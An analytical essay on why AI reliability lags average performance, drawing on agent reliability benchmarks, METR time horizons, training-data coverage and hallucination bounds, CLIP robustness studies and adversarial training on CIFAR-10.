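Whether the measured scores imply that these errors cluster depends on how many right answers a family requires. Four independent successes at 96% to 98% each would give 85% to 92%, close to the measured range. If a family requires sixteen (four attempts at each of four prompts), independent successes would give only 52% to 72%, so the errors would have to cluster in a few families to produce the measured scores.

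These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This removed questions that the models always answer correctly. The filter was not very strict, though, since a question that every model gets wrong 3% of the time still had a 46% chance of being kept.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because reasoning cannot recover a detail the model misread in the picture. For text alone, the most reliable models may therefore be more consistent than 85.8% suggests.

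### Which parts of reliability improved

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, has more chances to make a mistake than a model answering a single question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, using two benchmarks. GAIA consists of open-ended questions that take several steps to answer, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The researchers ran each task several times and calculated twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions. The project's online leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, describes how each dimension changed over 24 months of model releases.

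| Dimension | What the researchers compared | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs | Little progress |
| Robustness | Results before and after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; models still differ widely on rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success | Better calibration; mixed results on discrimination |
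| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Fewer violations, but serious ones remain, mostly wrong charges and refunds |

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that its stated confidence is higher on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. A model that solves 70% of its tasks and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

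The headline finding is that accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on open-ended questions. How much this means depends on how the researchers measured consistency. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, *p*, and compute

consistency = (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistent failure scores high because people can plan for it. For example, an airline that knows its agent can never rebook group tickets can send those customers to a person, but it can't do this if the agent fails at random.

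The consistency score can fall as an agent improves. An agent that goes from solving a task 10% of the time to solving it 40% of the time drops from 0.64 to 0.04. Suppose an old agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80, so its average consistency is 1. If a new agent still always solves the same 20 and solves each of the others half the time, accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and no task gets worse, but average consistency falls to 0.2. Pass^k alone does not have this flaw, but the gap between pass@k and pass^k does, since it is also zero for an agent that always fails.

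Surprisingly, smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Researchers at Princeton University attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more. That may be true, but a small model that fails the hard tasks every time would also score well on consistency. Comparing the models only on tasks that both can solve would distinguish between the two explanations.

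The formula cannot explain much of the flat overall trend, however. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and consistency of outcomes makes up only a third of the consistency part, so even a fall from 1 to 0 would lower the overall score by 0.11. Two other features of the score matter more. The measures for tool faults and changed formats, which make up two ninths of it, were already near the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues also sensibly leave safety out, because averaging would hide rare but severe harm, so the drop in rule violations does not count towards the total. The individual measures therefore support a narrower conclusion than the headline, namely that agents have become safer and better calibrated but their runs still vary a lot.

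### How success falls with task length

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. The research non-profit METR measures this effect with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mainly involve software, and professionals attempt most of them. For those tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. The model attempts each task six times.

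Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the curve that METR fits to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizons are the task lengths at which *p* is 50% and 80%.

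A simpler theory would be that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is its 50% horizon, its chance of success halves with every further *T*<sub>50</sub>:

*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32 *T*<sub>50</sub>, and setting it to 0.99 gives *t* = 0.0145 *T*<sub>50</sub>. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

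METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. The table takes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) and the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 5 minutes | about 1 minute | 0.2 | 1.6 minutes |
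| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour | about 0.1 | 3.9 hours |

The last row is the least certain. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then in March 2026 corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the new estimate. At 5.3 hours, the ratio would be about the same as for the other models.

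The ratios fall short of 0.32 because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model solved about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest, so only the last group were tasks it could do but sometimes failed. Pass^k was therefore about one third and pass@k about two thirds.

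A mixture like this lowers the 80% horizon. Suppose half of all tasks are of an easy kind, on which a model's 50% horizon is eight hours, and half are of a hard kind, on which it is 30 minutes. If each kind follows the constant-failure formula, the model's overall 50% horizon is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, almost exactly the figures for o3. Other mixtures would fit too, but the example shows that a model can have a short 80% horizon because it is dependable on most tasks and very bad at some, rather than because it is erratic.

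### Is reliability lagging or has it stalled?

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. For example, if errors in the instructions make 2% of the tasks impossible, no model can score 99%. But METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to those it measures, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. Both horizons grew roughly 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

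If the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon will trail the 50% horizon by a fixed amount of time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models would complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about nine months after they first complete half of them. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 29 seconds, which would put 99% success about 29 months behind 50% success. The constant-failure formula gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, so the 99% figure depends heavily on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

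The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they would have to grow in proportion if the curve's slope, β, were the same for every model. METR's main method estimates β separately for each model, so the horizons' similar growth is a finding. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version with a single β for all models, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's on eleven of twelve measures. This suggests that the slope has stayed roughly constant as models improved.

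On their preferred curve, though, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the 25-fold growth in 80% horizons between GPT-4 and GPT-5 took place within this nearly flat range, so that figure probably overstates the progress.

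The length of the 80% horizon is also disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too long. It distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a random task of that length. At 80% success, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the horizon for a random task is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for an average task and less than one minute for a random one.

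METR staff replied that their curve already uses every run on every task of a given length, easy or hard, so it nearly describes a random task. The reanalysis's author admitted misdescribing METR's method but stood by the shorter estimate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that METR had to estimate how long some tasks take humans. If an estimate is badly off, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length, and the reanalysis treats that as a real difference in difficulty.

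The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So on METR's benchmark, reliability lags behind average performance but is still improving.

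### Success rates on delegated work

Models look less reliable on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them, without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated over that period, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

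These figures do not fit a constant failure rate either. If the rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. As on METR's benchmark, the agents seem able to do some tasks at almost any length but fail at others even when they are short. Staff may also delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed.

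Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates gives a rough estimate of how the horizons changed. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. If these estimates are right, reliability at OpenAI improved much more slowly than average performance, contrary to METR's argument. But the fit relies on only two points, and the 80% horizon is far outside the range they cover.

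Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those from Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can score, which favours neat problems over messy real work, where feedback is often slow or unclear.

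METR largely agrees with that explanation. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and it found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. But the difference is probably smaller than a factor of 33, for several reasons.

Naam's METR-style horizons are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the conversion adds error. The human times also differ because METR's contractors are new to the code they work on, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. A job that takes a researcher an hour might take a contractor several, which makes METR's horizons look longer for the same work.

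Another problem, which Naam acknowledges, is that some delegated tasks are impossible because researchers ask for something that turns out to be unworkable or leave out details the agent needs. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the 80% horizon would be very short even for an agent that rarely made mistakes. Comparing agents with people doing the same tasks would show how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

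The average also covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the inference software that runs finished models. Researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning, even though they used them more across the stages of AI research between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report.

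The newest models have not closed this gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

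## Whether the training data covered the task

GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every run. One explanation for such failures is that the training data contained too few similar examples. On this view, scaling overcomes a limit of deep learning when it brings the task inside the training distribution, but the limit remains where the relevant cases are still rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a recent version of this explanation, stating that scaling has improved average performance while models keep failing on knowledge that rarely appears in their training text.

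Training data coverage fits the broad pattern of progress, since the web contains many worked arithmetic problems and almost no touch data from robot hands. It explains run-to-run failures less well, because a model that solves a task in four out of five attempts has evidently learned how to do it.

### How long the tail is

In many collections of natural data, a few kinds of case are very common and most are very rare. The standard model of this is a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on down the list. If there are *N* kinds, the *i*-th most common has the share

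*p*<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (*i* · *H*)

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, which makes the shares add up to 1.

If a driverless car can meet a million kinds of traffic situation, *H* is 14.4 and the most common kind makes up 7% of all situations. The thousandth most common kind turns up about once in 14,400 samples, and the millionth about once in 14.4 million. For a 95% chance of collecting at least one example, the developer needs about three times as many samples, which is 43,000 for the thousandth kind and 43 million for the millionth. If the car needs 100 examples of a situation to handle it, the developer needs about 1.4 million samples for the thousandth kind and 1.4 billion for the millionth.

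Even a large dataset therefore leaves a good chance that the next situation will be of a new kind:

| Samples collected | Chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind |
|---|---|
| 14,400 | 44% |
| 144,000 | 28% |
| 1.44 million | 13% |
| 14.4 million | 1.5% |

Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in data lowers this chance by about 16 percentage points. The chance falls faster in relative terms near the end only because the example has a fixed list of a million kinds, which real traffic does not have.

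Mentions in training text are similarly skewed. *LMEnt* (2025) counts linked mentions of people, places and things in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 993,000 had one mention, and only 13,000 had more than 1,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the open model OLMo-2-13B also follow a Zipf distribution. Bigger countries tend to get more mentions, so a model asked which of two countries is larger can do fairly well on average by picking the one mentioned more often. That shortcut goes wrong on large countries that people rarely write about.

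### Why rare cases have to be memorised

A network that has seen a kind of case only once can't work out a general rule for it, but it can memorise the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theory of why it should. Suppose a network learns to recognise birds from *n* photographs, and only one shows a kingfisher from behind. If such views make up about 1/*n* of all bird photographs, more will turn up in use, and memorising the label will help the network classify them. It won't help if the photograph is a one-off. The network can't tell from one example which is true, so it has to memorise both kinds to reach the lowest possible error.

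Feldman measures memorisation as

mem = *P*(correct label | trained with the example) − *P*(correct label | trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it saw that example in training. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner.

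Privacy research provides some support, because private training methods limit how much a model can memorise about any one example. In one case Feldman cites, such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, which would lower accuracy somewhat even if memorisation did not matter.

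Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use a related idea to explain scaling laws. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, that a model either has a unit or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used units first. The *k*-th unit helps with a share of inputs

*p*<sub>k</sub> ∝ *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>

If learning a unit takes τ examples, then a model trained on *D* examples learns every unit for which *Dp*<sub>k</sub> is at least τ. The number of units it learns is

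*n* ∝ (*D*/τ)<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>

and its avoidable loss falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for a family of small language models. With that value, learning ten times as many units takes 12 times the data and lowers the avoidable loss by only 17%. The measurement ignores the floor in the loss, and an exponent twice as large would make the reduction 32%. Either way, a model can pick up a great many rare skills while its average loss barely moves.

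They tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles were far more common in the training data than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump, perhaps because predicting a token draws on several units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

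### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which can only be learned individually, from systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. It proves that a model trained to predict text must make false statements about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

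Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In the traffic example, 44% of the first 14,400 situations would be the only one of their kind, which matches the 44% chance of an unseen kind. So about 20% of birthday statements in fresh text will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, will make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It can only guess their birthdays, and 364 guesses out of 365 are wrong, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

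Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here err is the rate of false answers, *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, *s* is 0.2, *w* is 364 and *N* is 100 million. The error rate is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. With the same *s*, the lower bound drops to about 8% for a million statements and is negative, and so uninformative, for 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. With 100 million statements, its error rate need not exceed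 20.1%.

The bound applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, though it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Coverage limits which arbitrary facts a model can learn, and later training determines whether it guesses at the rest. Kalai and colleagues blame current tests for encouraging guesses, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

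The bound also does not account for every kind of false statement. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles are mentioned several times online, so their argument does not explain the invented references that language models became notorious for.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

If coverage matters, a model should do better on facts that more of its training documents mention. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on quiz questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000, or roughly ten percentage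 points for every tenfold increase.

The count is crude, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. As a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, most of which the original model had also got wrong.

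Kandpal and colleagues doubted that scaling would solve the problem. Different collections of web text covered much the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so another collection would mostly add more of the same. They extrapolated that a model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare facts, although the paper's introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup>. When they put the right Wikipedia paragraph into the input, the dependence on training documents disappeared.

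More recent work confirms that frequency matters but suggests the forecast was too pessimistic. *NanoKnow* (2026) finds that a small open model is more than twice as accurate when over 50 training documents contain the answer as when one to five do. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on obscure facts with more than one verified account. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best open-weight model with over a trillion. Larger models evidently know many more obscure facts, though even that model left out part of the answer almost half the time.

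For the strongest models, the difficulty may have moved from storing rare facts to recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

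GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

These results weaken the simple version of the coverage explanation, because a model trained on the same data gave much better answers once it had time to think. But recall still depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Developers take care to include Wikipedia, so a fact from a little-read article is much better covered than one that appears only in a town council's minutes. The dialect gaps Held and colleagues measured also fit the explanation, since varieties of English with fewer speakers online improved more slowly.

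### Rare objects and unfamiliar photographs

Researchers have run similar tests on images, often with CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match web images with their captions. It can then sort photographs into new categories without labelled examples by checking which category name fits each photograph best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked whether the categories were new to the models. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time a concept became ten times as common. This was still true after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

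They then collected photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and wormsnakes. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these than on ImageNet. Some of that gap may not be due to rarity, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes. The gap also narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. Neither score can exceed 100%, so the gap had to narrow eventually, but the trend is evidence against the idea that scaling helps only with common concepts.

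Coverage also involves the conditions in which an object appears. Models did worse on the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, even though the categories were the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on this and other natural shifts. Better models do better on shifted images too, so they defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy to expect from its ordinary score:

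ρ = acc<sub>shifted</sub> − β(acc<sub>ordinary</sub>)

The function β is a curve fitted to standard models. If standard models that score 80% on ordinary images usually score 68% on the shifted ones, a model that scores 80% and 74% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Most techniques meant to make models robust did not help on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped, and only slightly. The best gains on shifts of this type were 1 to 2 points, and some models trained on 100 times more data gained nothing. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same close link between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data in satellite images and wildlife photographs. The link was weaker for tissue samples, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data can reverse it.

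CLIP was the first big improvement. Its accuracy fell by only 6 points on the new ImageNet photographs, compared with 12 for most earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes: the number of images, the mix of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. Neither model was more robust. Earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out the number of images. The main cause was the more varied mix of images in CLIP's training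 data.

This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because it separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied web images that nobody had labelled. But data is not always decisive. On one of five ImageNet variants in *CLIMP* (2026), a model with a different architecture beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images.

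CLIP may also have succeeded because its training data contained images like those in the tests. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and simulated weather to photographs, and these distortions are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that web images almost never contain, such as rebuilding a picture out of tiny unrelated photographs. Models scored much lower on these than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied more.

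Li, Klein and colleagues deliberately made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess, so this result supports the coverage explanation less than it seems to. They also showed the images to 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. Those models had learned to cope with distortions that were largely missing from their training data, which a simple coverage account would not predict.

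### What counts as covered

Mathematics is harder to explain by coverage. Language models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the training text cannot have contained the proofs. The text may still have covered the techniques, but this explanation is circular if the only evidence of coverage is the model's success. Researchers need a definition of coverage that they can apply before they test the model.

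Counting familiar words is too lenient a test of whether the training data covered a task. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the training text of a 3.36-billion-parameter model contained 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a school science test, yet the model scored only 74%. Requiring the text to contain the whole problem and its solution is too strict, because new proofs and almost all sums of two ten-digit numbers would then count as uncovered.

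The distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts suggests a better definition of coverage. Coverage can be the number of documents that state an arbitrary fact, or the number of examples of each step that a systematic task requires. A proof that combines ten familiar techniques in a new order would then be covered, but a proof that depends on an idea that appears in no text would not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives this definition some support by arguing that models can combine rare examples they have memorised to handle new cases.

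The steps are hard to list. People may not know which steps a hard theorem needs until someone has proved it. Michaud and colleagues have an automatic method for finding a model's units of skill, but it uses the model's own gradients, so it can't provide a list that is independent of the model. Even a complete list would leave much unexplained, because a thousand techniques can form 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences of ten, and a model that has learned every technique still has to find which sequence to try.

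### When developers make the missing cases

Developers also no longer depend on what people happen to have written or photographed. They can generate training examples with a program or another model. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Both methods can make a rare case common in training and add solutions that no person ever wrote.

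If developers can produce training data themselves, the coverage explanation predicts slow progress where examples are expensive to generate or hard to score. A forecaster who looked only at the web in 2019 would instead have expected slow progress on anything people seldom write about, such as long formal proofs. A program can produce a million unusual algebra problems and check the answers, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. It can also simulate a rare traffic situation, but only if someone has thought of it or the simulator happens to produce it.

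Generated data does not remove the dependence on frequency, which Udandarao and colleagues also found in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with synthetic captions. Image classifiers trained on 300 million synthetic images are still vulnerable to attack, so even a large volume of generated data does not protect against every kind of failure.

### What would refute the explanation

One simple counting error is evidence against coverage as a complete explanation. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and attribute the error mainly to the fact that language models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. If they are right, DeepSeek-V3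 had enough data but lacked a way to use it. However, R1's additional training on reasoning may have covered spelling words out, so the example isn't conclusive.

A stronger test would reverse the deletion experiment of Kandpal and colleagues. Researchers would find cases that a model consistently gets wrong, add training examples until those cases are as common as ones it gets right, and train the model again. The new examples would have to differ from the test cases so that the model couldn't pass by memorising answers. If the model kept failing, coverage would be the wrong explanation for those failures.

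Most researchers cannot afford to train a frontier model twice, but they could run a cheaper test on any model with public training data. They would count the training examples of each step a task requires, use half of the tasks to estimate how many examples the model needs, and predict its results on the other half. They would also predict those results using only how hard people find each task. If adding the counts did not make that second prediction more accurate, coverage would explain little about which tasks the model can do.

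## Why inputs chosen to cause failure still succeed

Developers can add training examples of rare inputs, but they cannot cover every input an attacker might choose. CIFAR-10, the usual test for attacks on image recognition, consists of 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If an attacker may change each number by up to 8, one photograph has about 10<sup>3,780</sup> possible versions, nearly all of which look the same to a person.

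An adversarial example is an altered version of an input, chosen because the model gets it wrong. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes for comparison an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. Under attack it scores 0%, because every photograph has a version within the allowed limit on changes that the network gets wrong.

### How tiny changes add up

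Goodfellow and colleagues, who got a network to label a panda a gibbon, explained that many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a network's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with weights of equal size but different signs. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels out. The score typically moves about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as it would if only one number changed. An attacker who knows the signs can push every term in the same direction without changing any number more than the noise does. This moves the score 3,072 times as far as changing one number would, or about 55 times as far as the noise typically does.

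Over short distances, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for attackers to use the same method in small steps. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each input number to increase the loss. They shift every number slightly in that direction, undo any part of the change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. Ten steps are often enough to find an error that random sampling might never find.

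### Putting the attacker into the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution, Σ *p*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*x*). Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause by altering it:

min<sub>θ</sub> Σ *p*(*x*) · max<sub>|δ| ≤ 8/255</sub> *ℓ*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ)

Here θ is the network's parameters and δ is the alteration, which may change each number by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the developer chooses θ to reach the outer minimum. In practice, the computer attacks each training image and then adjusts the network to classify the altered version correctly. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

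The change of objective matters most when harmful alterations are rare. If one in a million versions of a photograph causes an error, the average loss over all versions is close to zero, but the maximum is as high as if every version caused one. The min-max objective still averages these maximum losses over photographs drawn from the usual distribution. It protects a small neighbourhood around each of those photographs, with no guarantee outside those neighbourhoods.

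Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Since nobody can check 10<sup>3,780</sup> versions of each photograph, testers run a standard set of strong attacks and count the photographs that the network still classifies correctly. The resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes it is much too high. On RobustBench, attacks designed for particular defences lowered one score from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

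### What more computation has bought

The table gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among each year's leaderboard entries, counting only scores that held up under the best known attack. No entry from 2022 beat the 2021 record.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
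| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

This is real progress on a worst-case measure, but more computation alone produces very little of it. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks and found that the best robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times more computation would raise 71% to just under 73%. That corresponds to errors falling with an exponent of about 0.025, compared with the 0.11 that Thompson and colleagues estimated for ordinary image recognition.

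At that rate, getting from 71% to 90% would take about 20 billion times more computation. This estimate is very rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would give seven million times, and 0.005 would give 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> times.

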